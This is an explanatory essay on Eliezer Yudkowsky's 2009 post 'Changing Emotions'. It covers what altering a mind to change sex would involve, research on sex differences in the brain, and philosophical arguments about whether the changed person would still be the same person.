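# Yudkowsky's "Changing Emotions": what it would take to rewrite a mind safely

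## The post and the wish it examines

*Changing Emotions* is a blog post about how hard it would be to deliberately alter a human mind while keeping the person intact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, published it on 5 January 2009. He takes a wish that people make casually, to spend a week as the opposite sex, and works out what would have to change in a man's brain to grant it. He uses this example to raise the larger question of which changes to human emotions would be worth making, and who could make them safely.

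Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote almost daily for Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human judgement that he shared with the economist Robin Hanson. Seven weeks after "Changing Emotions" appeared, he announced LessWrong, a forum to which his posts later moved. Readers were still commenting on the post in 2024.

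The post is the eighteenth of 26 in Yudkowsky's Fun Theory series, as listed in LessWrong Wiki's *The Fun Theory Sequence*. The series is about what would make a very long and very good future worth living in. Yudkowsky wrote it in response to an old complaint, made by George Orwell and other critics, that authors seem unable to imagine a utopia where anyone would want to live. He adds, in a passage reproduced on GreaterWrong's *Fun Theory* page, that conservatives routinely present endless boredom as a decisive argument against longer lives and against all of transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed present human limits of body and mind.

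One way to prevent boredom is to expand what a mind can feel. In *Sensual Experience*, an earlier post in the series, Yudkowsky imagined adding new senses, with new brain areas to support them, so that writing a computer program might feel as physical as riding a motorcycle. He said this would require something smart enough to rewrite human brains without breaking them. He also favoured keeping the old senses, partly to preserve a person's existing memories. Adding new emotions is a bolder step, because emotions influence what a person wants, while senses supply information. Both are forms of self-modification, a deliberate change that an agent makes, or has others make, to its own mind. Adding emotions means changing the emotional architecture, which consists of the brain systems that produce emotions and their connections to perception, memory and choice.

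### Where the post came from

Yudkowsky opens with a passage from *Eon*, a science-fiction novel by Greg Bear, in which a character with a rebuilt mind keeps a journal describing emotions that no human has felt. One lies between sexual love and the joy of thinking. Another is the reverse of pain, a signal of healing and growth. People feel the most complex one only if they stay conscious while their minds change from one configuration to the next. Yudkowsky calls this "a fine and desirable future", but he complains that people underestimate the difficulty and notes that Bear's character had superintelligent help.

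The remark that finally provoked Yudkowsky came from the Extropians mailing list, where technological optimists argued about the far future through the 1990s. A member had talked of creating a female but "otherwise identical" copy of himself. Yudkowsky gives neither name nor date, but the list's archive contains similar talk. In a 1999 exchange titled *Re: Genetic Sex change operations?*, a man who liked the idea of spending a couple of years in a cloned female body asked whether genetic engineers would need any creativity to design it from his genome, or whether there was a one-to-one correspondence. Another member answered that it would take little creativity and went on to discuss chromosomes, but neither of them mentioned the brain that would be moved into the new body.

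Some members had noticed the gap. When the question came up in January of that year whether a change of gender would mean engineering parts of the mind, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1999) replied "Most likely yes", and added that what to change would depend on the goal. He thought it impractical to convert a whole brain. He could imagine an adjustable setting for sexual preference somewhere in the hypothalamus, a small region deep in the brain that governs hormones and drives, but he compared the wiring there to spaghetti code, a programmers' term for badly tangled software.

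Yudkowsky had played with the subject as a teenager. His 1997 message *Re: EXTRO-3* lists questions he would have liked to ask at a conference session on the future of gender. He thought emotional differences between the sexes came from the different evolutionary advantages and disadvantages of reproduction for each, and asked what would happen if people designed their emotions instead, and whether they would invent new ones. He asked how dating would change if the law required parents to be emotionally incapable of harming their child. He also asked whether people would keep their emotions, take on those of the other sex, or "go nuts" if a government tried to stamp out prejudice by making everyone change sex annually. He offered these questions as entertainment and said he could supply an unlimited number. But the last one, which he tried to answer twelve years later, already separates a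 change of body from a change of emotions and allows that the combination might fail.

### Four layers of change

Yudkowsky's example is a man who becomes a woman for a while, and he expects the opposite case to be similar. He is writing about someone who wants to try the change out of curiosity. People who transition appear mainly in the comments, where several of them compared the argument with their own experience. He remarks that nobody has a single M or F attribute that an engineer could flip in one step. The engineer has to deal with everything in the brain that is sex-typed, meaning that it differs on average between males and females. Yudkowsky works down through these differences layer by layer.

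Yudkowsky starts with the body alone. One strip of the cortex holds a map of the skin, and a neighbouring strip holds a map for moving the muscles. The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, keeps movements smooth and stores much of the skill gained through practice. All of this fits the man's current body, so a body with different proportions would require changes to the maps, reflexes and skills. Yudkowsky gives the example of a martial arts master, who would no longer be a master in the female body. He could practise for another year, or an AI could adjust his skills to what they would have been in that body. To do so, the AI would have to work out the results of training that never took place.

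A transgender reader, a few years into transition, supported Yudkowsky's point from experience. After starting hormones in early winter, the reader returned to distance running in late spring and had to concentrate just to avoid falling. For about a year, the felt map of the body lagged behind the body itself. This is only one person's recollection, but it suggests that the relearning is real and that the brain can manage it in months without engineering, so the first layer may require only time. Someone visiting a new body for only a week, though, would spend it stumbling unless the brain were remapped in advance.

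Yudkowsky then turns to sex, which he suspects is what men mostly have in mind when they ask. Suppose an engineer connects the remapped regions to the brain's pleasure centre. The man now has sensation from the new anatomy, but he feels it through the old circuitry and still desires women. Yudkowsky writes that he is wearing the female body "like a suit of clothing". A reader, Doug S., corrected the anatomy here. The tissue that becomes the penis in a male embryo becomes the clitoris in a female one, so an engineer matching part to part would pair those two. The correction supports Yudkowsky's argument more than it weakens it, because the vagina has only a vestigial counterpart in the male body. The old map has nothing to carry over for that region, so somebody must decide what it should feel like.

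It is also unclear whether attraction would stay the same, because a body makes hormones that reach the brain. One reader who had taken hormones reported that everything smelled different, that tastes in food changed with the smells, and that sexual orientation swung back and forth. An engineer could presumably block such effects, but would first have to know whether the man wanted them blocked.

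The man may protest that he meant something deeper, that he wanted to be the female version of himself. Yudkowsky doubts that this phrase refers to anyone. He recalls that when someone said Obama would not have become President if he hadn't been black, someone else replied that he wouldn't have been Obama. Likewise, if the man's father had passed on an X chromosome instead of a Y, a different child would have grown up, who would no more be this man than a twin sister would. The Y carries genes with no analogue on the X, and some of them helped shape his brain.

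One could still try to create a female version of the man by stopping his body, replacing the Y chromosome in every cell with his father's X, and restarting him. He would then have a genome that a daughter of the same parents could have had, but his brain would have grown under the original genome, and its neurons would already be connected in a male pattern. Yudkowsky supposes that at best the circuits would slowly rewire themselves into a half-finished mixture, and at worst the man would go into a permanent seizure and die. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know, and he cites nothing for either outcome. The firm part of his argument is that genes have much of their effect on a brain while it is growing, and replacing a chromosome later cannot repeat that growth.

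Even the genes of a "female version" could be chosen in more than one way. The list member who answered the question about the cloned body in 1999 described two methods: blocking masculinization in the fetus, which gives a sterile female with an X and a Y, or doubling the man's single X. Yudkowsky's use of the father's X is a third. The three methods produce different genomes, and each could arguably be called the genome of the same man's "female version".

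The engineer would also have to rearrange the brain, with its billions of neurons and trillions of synapses, into the kind that develops in a woman. A person spends decades learning to run the brain he has, including how to calm himself or notice that he is about to lose his temper, and Yudkowsky compares this expertise to a judo expert's command of a body. The man would be a beginner with the new kind of brain, so the engineer would have to write in new skills along with the new connections. Yudkowsky says that if he fell asleep and woke up as a woman in this full sense, he doesn't think he would call her "me". This raises the problem of personal identity, which is the question of what makes a person at one time the same person as someone at another time. He goes on to consider a slower change, which might preserve continuity (an unbroken chain of small psychological changes linking the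 earlier person to the later one), and a double brain that could still run the old memories.

### What an omnipotent wish-granter would have to settle

The same wish could refer to any of the four operations. A man who says he would like to be a woman for a week may want to know how another body moves, what sex is like for a woman, who he would have been as a woman, or how women think. Someone able to rearrange every atom in his head would still have to ask him which one he meant, as Sandberg had conceded in half a sentence ten years before.

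The fourth reading can itself be divided. A later commenter objected that Yudkowsky had conflated becoming a woman, becoming a typical woman, and becoming the woman one would have been with other chromosomes. Women vary a great deal, so the first allows a much broader range of outcomes than the other two, and some of those outcomes may be much closer to the man as he is.

Yudkowsky had made a related argument a little over a year earlier. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), he imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user sets the probability of a reset for each outcome. If a fair coin has a 99% chance of triggering a reset on heads and a 1% chance on tails, the odds shift from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In Yudkowsky's example, a fire traps the user's mother in a building. The user, who is in a wheelchair and cannot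 go in, sets the device to favour futures in which she is further from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If the user forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.

The user asked for distance, but he wanted his mother alive, unhurt, not terrified and still in touch with the people she knows, along with a great many other things that nobody thinks to list. Yudkowsky measures the size of that list by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that would generate it, which is finite but very large. He therefore concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

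"Change sex" also leaves out most of what the wish would involve. A speaker can leave out the details of "get my mother out" because a human listener with similar values fills them in, and those of "change sex" because the listener never has to build anything. In a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky insisted that the 2007 argument is about how complex human values are, and that he never meant it to show that a superintelligence could not understand or predict them. Likewise, a wish-granter with perfect English and perfect neuroscience could describe all four operations but would still need the man to choose.

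The man is in one respect worse off than the user of the Outcome Pump, who knows what he wants in the sense that he could rank any rescue you showed him. A genie that shared all the user's standards of judgement could therefore act without a wish. Among genies powerful enough to matter, Yudkowsky considers only this kind safe. The man may have no ranking of the four layers, because he has never realized that there are four. Such a genie would have to work out what he would choose once someone had explained them, and he might choose none. Value stability, which means an agent keeps caring about the same things while it changes in other ways, is also at risk. The user will judge whatever happens at the fire by the values he had before it, but a man who asks for a different brain may come out with different values and no wish to change back.

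Yudkowsky's candidate for the wish-granter is what he calls Friendly AI, a self-improving AI designed to act on human values. He had described the design at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. In the 2009 post, the AI's task would be to look ahead and find a path of change that doesn't kill the person who takes it. The alternative he gives is for people to plunge ahead themselves and hope to grow faster than their problems.

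### Wishers who mean to keep their own minds

Several readers thought Yudkowsky had analyzed a wish that hardly anyone makes. Doug S. suggested that putting on the female body, and letting the brain adapt to its shape and hormones, might be close enough to what people mean. Another reader agreed, and thought a man who says he wants to be a woman wants to be a particular woman from *The Matrix* for a week while keeping his own mind, which would require only the first layer, the change of body.

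Yudkowsky's own material gives them some support. The epigraph of his 2007 post comes from the Open-Source Wish Project, whose contributors tried to draft wishes without loopholes. Their wish for immortality specifies "my current body containing my current mental state". It seems that people who draft wishes carefully protect the mind first. Yudkowsky also uses the verb "to ranma around" for switching from one sex to the other and back, after the hero of a Japanese comic who turns into a girl when splashed with cold water. Doug S. pointed out that Ranma considers himself male the whole time.

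Still, some people want the deeper change. A woman wrote that she would love to experience "the full onslaught of adult-male thinking and being" and keep the knowledge afterwards; she did not need a male body, as long as she thought she had one. She wanted roughly the fourth layer without the first. Yudkowsky recalled that everyone he had heard express the wish was male, but he suspected this might be an accident of whose wishes reached him, and she is a counterexample. A handful of comments under a blog post can't establish how common each reading is, but they show that people use the same words to mean different things.

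Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that he was responding to the man on the mailing list, who wanted a copy both female and "otherwise identical". The layers work well against that claim. Changing only the body would leave the copy nearly identical to him but female only in body, while changing the brain too would make her female throughout but keep much less of him the same. The man had talked as if he could have both without this tradeoff.

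The reply only partly succeeds. Yudkowsky is quoting two words from memory, and whoever wrote them may have meant what Doug S. describes, the same mind in another body. In that case the phrase needs only modest changes to account for the maps, the skills and the hormones. Near the end of the post, Yudkowsky also offers "I'd like to try being the opposite sex for a week" as his standard example of hidden difficulty, and that sentence doesn't mention identical copies. Anyone who says it and means a change of body can accept the point about the martial artist and ignore most of his other points.

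The objection is weaker against the argument about emotions. The summary from LessWrong's wiki, which a reader reposted in *[SEQ RERUN] Changing Emotions* (2013), puts new emotions first, as something to attempt only with superintelligent help, "and slowly and conservatively even then". It treats the change of sex as an illustration. Someone who wants to feel what Bear's character felt cannot settle for the first layer, because a new body with the old emotions is no use to that person. Whether sex is a good illustration depends on how strongly sex-typed the human brain is, and Yudkowsky mostly assumes the answer in the post.

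## How far apart male and female brains are, and how well a brain tolerates change

Yudkowsky's argument that changing sex would not be easy rests on two claims about brains. The first is that evolution produced separate male and female designs, each "self-consistent", so a man changing from one to the other would pass through untested arrangements. The second is that brains tend to fail when their parts leave the range in which evolution tuned them. *Changing Emotions* covers the first claim in a single sentence. Yudkowsky had argued for the second at length the day before, in *Growing Up is Hard*.

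### The dispute in the comments

A transgender woman writing as adept42 thought Yudkowsky had assumed that gendered behaviour is hard-wired at birth. She argued that we only observe such behaviour in social settings, so we should presume that each piece of it has a social origin until biology proves otherwise. She compared her own change of gender to a change of religion. She also worried that talk of hard-wiring makes male violence look impossible to reduce.

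Yudkowsky answered that the experimental evidence for sex differences was definite, and pointed her to *The Blank Slate*, Steven Pinker's book against the idea that upbringing alone forms the mind. He also cited transgender people, some of whom have known since childhood that they were one of the girls, or one of the boys, whatever others expected. If brains had no sex, he wrote, these people "could just construct a gender that matched their body". He added that a transgender reader of an earlier version had more or less agreed with him.

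Zack M. Davis, a reader who later wrote about the post at great length, objected to adept42 putting the burden of proof on those who favor nature over nurture. He said each trait needs its own evidence. That seems right, though it applies to Yudkowsky's argument too. The distress of someone who has always felt like one of the girls suggests that something in the brain resists social pressure, but we can't tell from it how large that something is. A few circuits that govern the felt shape of the body might be enough to cause that distress, with the rest of the brain much the same in both sexes.

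Some neuroscientists have similarly generalized to the whole brain from a few tiny structures in and around the hypothalamus that differ between men and women and look reversed in transgender people. *After the trans brain*, a critique of this research, objects that they write of "male brains" and "female brains" on this basis.

A bisexual man who had dated both sexes told Yudkowsky that he was overestimating how different men and women are. The man found it easier to imagine himself as a woman than as a jock or a hardcore social conservative. Another reader replied that the size of the difference depends on which traits one cares about. *Feminism, gender medicine and beyond* cites a review of 26 meta-analyses in which nearly all the sex differences in mental traits were small or close to zero.

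In *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* (2023), Davis compares the sexes using Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread within each group. He puts d at about 0.5 for agreeableness, 0.4 for neuroticism and 0.2 for short-term memory, against 2.6 for muscle mass. A d of 0.5 means that the average woman is more agreeable than about 69% of men, and a d of 2.6 means that the average man has more muscle than 99.5% of women.

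### Mosaics and classifiers

Men's brains are on average 9% to 12% larger than women's, according to the review *Pain mechanisms in the transgender individual*. For Yudkowsky, it matters more whether the features within one person's brain are consistently male-typical or female-typical. In *Sex beyond the genitalia*, Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015) examined MRI scans of 1,400 people from four datasets and found that men and women overlapped substantially in every region and connection. They then looked at the features that differed most between the sexes. No more than 8% of the brains in any sample were at the male end on all of these features or at the female end on all of them. Most people had a mixture, which the team called a mosaic. Joel draws the conclusion stated in the title of her paper *Human brains do not belong to two distinct types*, and says it holds whether nature or nurture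 produces the differences.

Critics replied within months. Marco Del Giudice and colleagues argued in a letter, listed in Mind Hacks' *No male and female brain types* (2017), that the method systematically misses large and consistent sex differences. A reanalysis of Joel's data correctly classified brains by sex 69% to 77% of the time. Adam Chekroud and colleagues reached 93% accuracy on a different dataset (95% confidence interval 89.5% to 94.9%), according to the review *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?*. They still agreed that there is no strict dichotomy between male and female brains.

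Joel (2015), in *Response to “Mosaic Brains?”*, welcomed her critics' simulations and said they strongly supported her conclusions. A later study from her side of the debate, *Analysis of Human Brain Structure*, found that a computer can correctly guess sex from brain structure about 80% of the time, but that knowing two people's sexes reveals very little about how alike their brains are. The kinds of brain common among women are also common among men, and large sex differences appear only in how often certain rare kinds occur.

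Some arithmetic shows how both sides can be right. If men and women differ by d = 0.5 on each of n brain features that vary independently, the best guess of a person's sex is correct with probability Φ(½ × 0.5 × √n), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x standard deviations. One feature gives 60% accuracy, ten give 79% and forty give 94%. Yet the share of people who fall on their own sex's side of the midpoint on all ten features is only 0.6 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.6%. Real brain features are correlated, so the true figures will differ, but many features together still allow a good guess even though few people are consistent on all of them.

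Brain activity may separate the sexes more sharply than anatomy does. In 2024 Srikanth Ryali and colleagues at Stanford trained a deep-learning model on scans of about 1,500 young adults at rest, and it told men from women more than 90% of the time. A commenter at The Argument stressed that the model's internal data formed two completely separate clusters when plotted. These clusters are weaker evidence of two kinds of brain than they look, because the model was trained to tell the sexes apart and its internal data would therefore emphasize their differences over what they share.

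Brain size complicates this, since a classifier can tell male from female brains fairly well from size alone. Some meta-analyses found that most regional differences disappear after correcting for head size. *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* also describes work by Williams and colleagues, who agreed that many earlier studies had reported false differences because their samples were small and they corrected poorly for brain size. But after making those corrections in a sample of 40,028 people, the team still found sex differences in total volume, surface area and other measures. Height accounted for only 39% of the gap.

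### Which of these findings the post needs

Average differences are enough for a classifier to distinguish male from female brains. Yudkowsky's argument requires a stronger claim, that the parts of a male brain depend on each other being male, so a mixture would malfunction. He says that a man who had his Y chromosome replaced would at best end up as "a half-baked cross between male brain and female brain". The mosaic finding counts against his claim, because most people's brains already mix male-typical and female-typical features, at least as far as MRI can show.

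Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that each person's mosaic of "male" and "female" brain features grew together from the start, each part adjusting to the others, and that nobody has shown an engineer could assemble the same mixture in an adult. Scanners also measure the size of regions and the broad connections between them, so they miss most of the detail that an emotion depends on. Sex differences do exist at that finer scale, and *The Sexual Dimorphic Synapse* reviews evidence for them in synapses, the junctions between neurons. But these differences vary from region to region, with no sign that the whole brain becomes masculine or feminine together. According to *Recommendations for sex/gender neuroimaging research*, even a short period of stress can switch a feature of an animal's brain from its "female" to its "male" form, so at least some features can change separately from the rest.

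The post's argument also works with a weaker premise, that sexual attraction and a few other emotions run on circuits that differ between the sexes, and that a man's memories and habits rely on those circuits. Rebuilding them would then disturb the rest of his mind, however similar the rest was to a woman's. One reader defended Yudkowsky this way, pointing out that he says only that genes on the Y chromosome "tweaked your brain to some extent". That wording fits the evidence much better than his talk of rearranging trillions of synapses. The mosaics would also make the engineer's job easier, since some women's brains must be much closer to this man's than the average woman's is.

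### Parts tuned to one another

In *Growing Up is Hard*, Yudkowsky uses Williams syndrome as a counterexample to the idea that enlarging the human frontal cortex might produce something better than human. That idea rests on the fact that the frontal cortex grew, relative to the rest of the brain, as our ancestors became human. Williams syndrome occurs when a certain stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People with it are extremely sociable, and as children they lack the normal fear of strangers. They often speak early, in complex sentences, but may never learn basic arithmetic.

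Yudkowsky takes his explanation of Williams syndrome from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. In people with the syndrome, the back of the cortex is smaller than usual, but the frontal lobes are normal in size. Signals from the front, such as those that direct attention to people and to words, therefore have more influence than they should. This change in proportions is enough to alter what a person is good at and what they feel when they meet a stranger.

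Psychosis is his other example. According to the leading hypotheses he had read about, the cause was slightly too much dopamine in one place or too little glutamate in another. The imbalance was so subtle that researchers were still trying to find it, yet it can make an ordinary student believe that everyone in the room belongs to a conspiracy.

Yudkowsky argues that each part of the brain evolved with the other parts as its environment. Evolution has tested human brains billions of times, but testing makes a system robust only within the range tested, and if it works beyond that range, that is luck. A brain might tolerate one alteration, but the next would start further from familiar conditions, and by the sixth its tolerance might be used up. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's test for a proposed enhancement: if a simple mutation could have produced it, and it had no drawbacks,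 why doesn't the brain have it already?

Readers gave several answers. One was that the enhancement may have used too much energy when food was scarce, which is no longer a problem for most people. Another was that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, a limit that caesarean sections remove. These are good answers about intelligence, where the proposal is usually to increase something that takes a lot of resources. They are weaker for emotions, because plentiful food has no obvious bearing on how strongly fear should weigh against curiosity.

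Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had the biology backwards, and quoted the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano, who calls robustness a fundamental characteristic of living systems. The commenter conceded that a system that resists damage will also resist deliberate changes, so altering a brain would still be hard, but only because it kept returning to its old state. That is a much less frightening problem than the one Yudkowsky describes. Robin Hanson suggested speeding up every part of the brain by the same factor, or adding neurons everywhere in proportion and then searching for better relative sizes. Scaling everything together keeps the balance between the parts, but the search would alter it, and that is where Yudkowsky expects trouble. Somebody also objected that if a brain learns by linking events a certain interval apart, speeding it up might stop it learning properly, because the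 world would not have sped up with it.

A stronger reply is that the brain is plastic. People who suffer severe brain damage sometimes recover lost abilities because other regions take over. One reader proposed making a small enhancement, then giving the brain a few years to adapt before making another. The danger is that a person may not notice what else has changed. Another reader had taken the antidepressant Lexapro, which greatly improved his energy and mood but also made him stubborn and drew him into pointless arguments. He doubted that a less introspective person would have noticed the stubbornness.

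A sex change is in one way easier than these enhancements, because the end result would be a female brain, and female brains are known to work. The argument from tuning still applies to the stages in between, and to the double brain that Yudkowsky thinks the man would need to keep his memories.

### What hormones do to an adult brain

Gender-affirming hormone treatment offers a limited test of how adult brains respond to such changes. In a study published in 2006, Hilleke Hulshoff Pol and colleagues scanned eight transgender women and six transgender men before and during treatment. Total brain volume fell in the women and rose in the men, in each case towards the proportions typical of the sex they were transitioning to. The sample was small, and a change in volume doesn't show whether any circuit works differently.

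The transgender reader who had to relearn running also reported that, once their sense of their body had caught up with the changes, they could no longer remember how their original body had felt. Some old memories lost that detail but otherwise stayed intact. This is a much milder loss than Yudkowsky had feared, since he thought memories might become unreadable once the circuits beneath them changed. The reader still agreed with his thesis, saying that changing the mind to fit the body would have been an equally good solution but that changing the body was far easier.

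Accounts of emotional change vary in the comments on Davis's 2021 essay *Sexual Dimorphism in Yudkowsky’s Sequences, in Relation to My Gender Problems*. One person was sure only that their sex drive had changed, and attributed their extra crying to a new physical response to the same emotions. Another disagreed, saying that within days they had cried with happiness at a film for the first time and felt something unfamiliar and intense. Several commenters suspected a placebo effect. One had arranged a blind test with a friend, but the friend became too busy.

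Hormone treatment is a far smaller change than the rewrite Yudkowsky imagines. The hormones act over months or years, through receptors that men and women both have, and they leave a person's genes and decades of learning in place. The treatment shows that an adult brain can cope with different levels of hormones it already responds to.

### Davis's reading of the post

Davis, a programmer, had fantasized since puberty about turning into a woman, and he credits the post with teaching him how far that wish lay beyond existing technology. He takes it to show that hormones and surgery change some sex differences and leave many others as they were, so nobody can yet change sex completely. He also thinks that turning a man into a typical woman would remove his fantasy of how enjoyable it would be to be one, because women don't typically feel that way about being women. A woman who read this replied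 that she did find her own body interesting in much that way.

Davis argues that Yudkowsky's later statements are hard to reconcile with the post. In 2016 Yudkowsky wrote on Facebook that, in populations like the Bay Area's, probably "at least 20% of the ones with penises are actually women". In 2018 he wrote on Twitter that asking for a different pronoun is not lying, and that anyone who thinks it is has made a philosophical mistake. He added that technology would move people ever closer to where they want to be in "sexspace", and that hormone therapy "changes some things and leaves others constant". In *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*, Davis complains that Yudkowsky attacked the weakest version of the opposing view in the thread and ignored what medicine cannot yet do. Yudkowsky later looked at an essay in which Davis defended sex-based categories and agreed, without judging its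 empirical claims, that it was "not ontologically confused", a concession Davis thought too quiet.

The contradiction is weaker than Davis suggests. He allows that the 2016 statement could fit the post if transgender women have female-typed brains and the post concerns other men, but he finds this doubtful. Yudkowsky had drawn nearly that distinction in the 2009 comments, when he wrote of a male brain in a female body "or vice versa", so the 2016 statement added the 20% figure to an older idea. The remark about technology does not conflict with the post either, because the post never called the change impossible. Davis has a better case about emphasis, since a reader of the Twitter thread would learn little about the difficulties that fill the post.

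Other readers questioned Davis's quarrel with Yudkowsky. Davis took the thread as an attempt to intimidate people, but one reader had no trouble reading it another way. Another, responding to *Agreeing with Stalin in Ways That Exhibit Generally Rationalist Principles* (2024), wondered why Davis cared so much what Yudkowsky thought. Davis's claim about present technology doesn't depend on why he cares or on how the research on brains turns out, and the largest difference he cites is in muscle.

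## Whether the changed person would still be you

Suppose the engineering works. Every intermediate brain functions, and on the last morning a healthy woman wakes up in the bed where the man fell asleep. It is still unclear whether he has become her or she has replaced him. *Changing Emotions* contains two arguments that seem to show she has replaced him. The first is that no woman could have been born in this man's place and still have been him. The second is that if somebody rewrote his brain overnight, the woman who woke up would not be him. Yudkowsky makes these arguments a few paragraphs apart, and readers could easily take the first, which is about the past, as proof of the second, which is about the future.

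### The sister who was never born

The exchange about Obama is part of the argument about the past. Yudkowsky takes the reply to mean that there is no non-black Obama who could have failed to become President. If so, the original remark about the election has almost no content. On the standard account of such conditionals, anything follows from an impossible "if" clause, so it would be true both that a non-black Obama would have lost and that he would have won all fifty states. People who argue about the election are presumably imagining a politician with much the same talents but a different skin color, and don't care whether he would strictly be the same man.

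The philosopher Saul Kripke defended a stricter version of the idea. In *Naming and Necessity*, in a passage that appears in *Essentialism*, he asked how someone "from a totally different sperm and egg" could be "this very woman". On his view, called origin essentialism, a person could not have come from any other sperm and egg. A sperm carries either an X or a Y, so a daughter of this man's parents would have come from a different sperm and would have been someone else. But a brother from a different sperm would also have been someone else, so the argument doesn't depend on her sex. The comparison with a twin sister doesn't depend on sex either, since an identical twin brother would share the man's whole genome and still not be him.

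Kripke's view even leaves room for a female version of the man, because blocking masculinization in the fetus, as someone on the 1999 mailing list suggested, would produce her from the same sperm and egg. Yudkowsky's point that the Y chromosome shaped the man's brain would rule her out too. But the man's school also shaped his brain, and few people conclude that he couldn't have gone to a different one.

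Origin essentialism is itself open to dispute. Most people feel that they would never have existed if their parents hadn't met, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Essential vs. Accidental Properties* warns that this feeling does not straightforwardly support origin essentialism. The feeling is about what would have happened if their parents had never met, while origin essentialism is about what could have happened in any circumstances at all.

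Even if Yudkowsky is right about the sister, that doesn't settle the overnight case. The man who lies down tonight keeps his origin whatever an engineer does to him, so if identity required nothing more, the woman who wakes up would be him. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) describes a Camberwell Beauty, which is an egg, then a caterpillar, then a chrysalis, then a butterfly, and a single organism throughout. It could not have started out as a butterfly, but it becomes one. He contrasts it with an artist who paints a self-portrait and then repaints it as a portrait of his father. The self-portrait no longer exists, although the two pictures are more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly. Rewriting a brain might be like either of these.

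### From a sneeze to a double brain

Yudkowsky argues that identity can't depend on the number of altered neurons. When he sneezes, his eyes squeeze shut and billions of neurons in his visual cortex change their activity, but he is still there afterwards. He looks instead at the information in the brain, the pattern that makes one mind different from another. But a sneeze changes the activity of neurons only for a moment and doesn't alter the connections between them, so the example doesn't show that a person could survive billions of altered connections.

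Yudkowsky considers uploading, which means copying a mind into a computer, trivial by this measure, because the information stays the same even though the neurons are gone. Remapping the man's brain for a female body is more serious, and he considers it comparable to falling asleep, dreaming, forgetting the dreams and waking up as though no time had passed. People survive that every night, so the comparison suggests that the man would survive a change of body, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know what experiment could test this. He thinks rewriting the brain itself, a far larger change, would be "too sharp, if it happens all at once".

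The obvious remedy is to make the change slowly, but then the brain has to work at every intermediate stage, which is doubtful if its parts evolved to fit one another. The old memories also have to stay intelligible. Yudkowsky imagines the woman recalling how, as a man, she looked at photographs of Angelina Jolie. He describes a memory as a recorded pattern of activity in particular circuits. If those circuits no longer exist in their old form, the pattern cannot be replayed. Her whole past might seem alien to her, or she might be horrified by the person she was. An engineer could rewrite the memories to suit the new circuits, but then she would remember experiences that nobody had.

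Yudkowsky's solution is to keep the male circuits, add female ones and make the two work together in real time. The woman normally uses the female circuits, but when she remembers something from before the change, the male circuits that recorded it run again, so she can understand what the man felt. After she changes back, the man has to keep both sets of circuits working together, or he might "throw up" whenever he remembered his week as a woman. No human has ever had such a brain, so an engineer would have to build something outside the human range to keep the man while making him a woman.

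A man changed into a woman would not be a typical woman, either. She would never have been a little girl, and would have no memory of a school where girls called each other sluts for sleeping with boys. Yudkowsky sees no way to fix this while keeping her the same person. If the man wanted to find out what it is like to be a woman, he would learn only what it is like to be a woman who has a man's past and can still use a man's brain circuits.

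One reader thought the double brain was "protesting too much". The reader could remember having been disgusted by various things but no longer felt the disgust, thanks mostly to the internet, and had needed no second brain for this. This is one person's report about a few reactions, but most adults could say something similar about a childhood terror or a teenage crush. It suggests that Yudkowsky has conflated remembering that you once felt something, and when, with being able to feel it again. The double brain is needed only for feeling it again, and people routinely live without that ability.

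The example of faded disgust fits the woman better than the man who returns. She would remember desires that had faded, while he would feel a new disgust at something he remembers enjoying. That is less comfortable, but people also wince at things they did happily at nineteen, because they know they were the ones who did them.

### A hundred small steps

A simplified example shows the effect of changing a mind gradually. Suppose a mind consists of 100 features, such as memories, beliefs, desires and habits of feeling, and an engineer replaces a different one at each step. Stage 0 is the man and stage 100 is the woman. Any two neighbouring stages share 99 features, and someone who met them on successive days would notice little difference. Each additional step between two stages reduces the number of features they share by one, so stage 0 shares 50 with stage 50 and none with stage 100.

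Parfit distinguishes psychological connectedness from psychological continuity. Connectedness consists of direct links between a person at one time and a person at another, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that leads to an act, or a desire that persists. It comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when the number of links over a day is at least half the number in nearly everyone's actual life. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. If 100 shared features stand for a normal day, and each step replaces one of the original features, stages are strongly connected when they are no more than 50 steps apart. Stage 0 is then strongly connected to stage 50, and stage 50 to stage 100, so stages 0 and 100 are continuous even though they have no direct connection.

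This matters because identity is transitive: if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, as the example shows, so it can't be what identity consists in. Continuity can. On what Parfit calls the psychological criterion, the woman at stage 100 is therefore the same person as the man, as long as the continuity has the right kind of cause and nobody else is continuous with him in the same way. (Versions of the criterion differ over whether an engineer is the right kind of cause. Parfit argues that we needn't choose between them.)

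Making the changes gradually therefore preserves identity, but they can still be surprisingly fast. An engineer who replaced all 100 features in one night would leave no links to the original man, while one who replaced 50 tonight and 50 tomorrow would meet Parfit's standard on both nights. It is hard to believe that taking one extra night determines whether the man survives.

The numbers also depend on how much of the mind the engineer has to replace. If only 30 of the 100 features differ between this man and the woman he becomes, 70 survive even an overnight change, well above half. Yudkowsky would probably answer that the memories go too, because they need the old circuits. Losing them would lower the total sharply, which is why so much of his case depends on his premise about memory. If people can remember without reliving, as the reader with the faded disgust does, most of those links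 survive and the sudden change is much less deadly than he supposes.

Parfit thinks connectedness is more important than continuity, "both in theory and in practice". If that is right, the man should not be content with a slow path to stage 100. He would reach it as the same person, but would have no more in common with the woman he becomes than with a stranger. This is a better reason for the double brain than the one about throwing up. Gradual change provides continuity, and keeping the old circuits preserves some direct links to the end.

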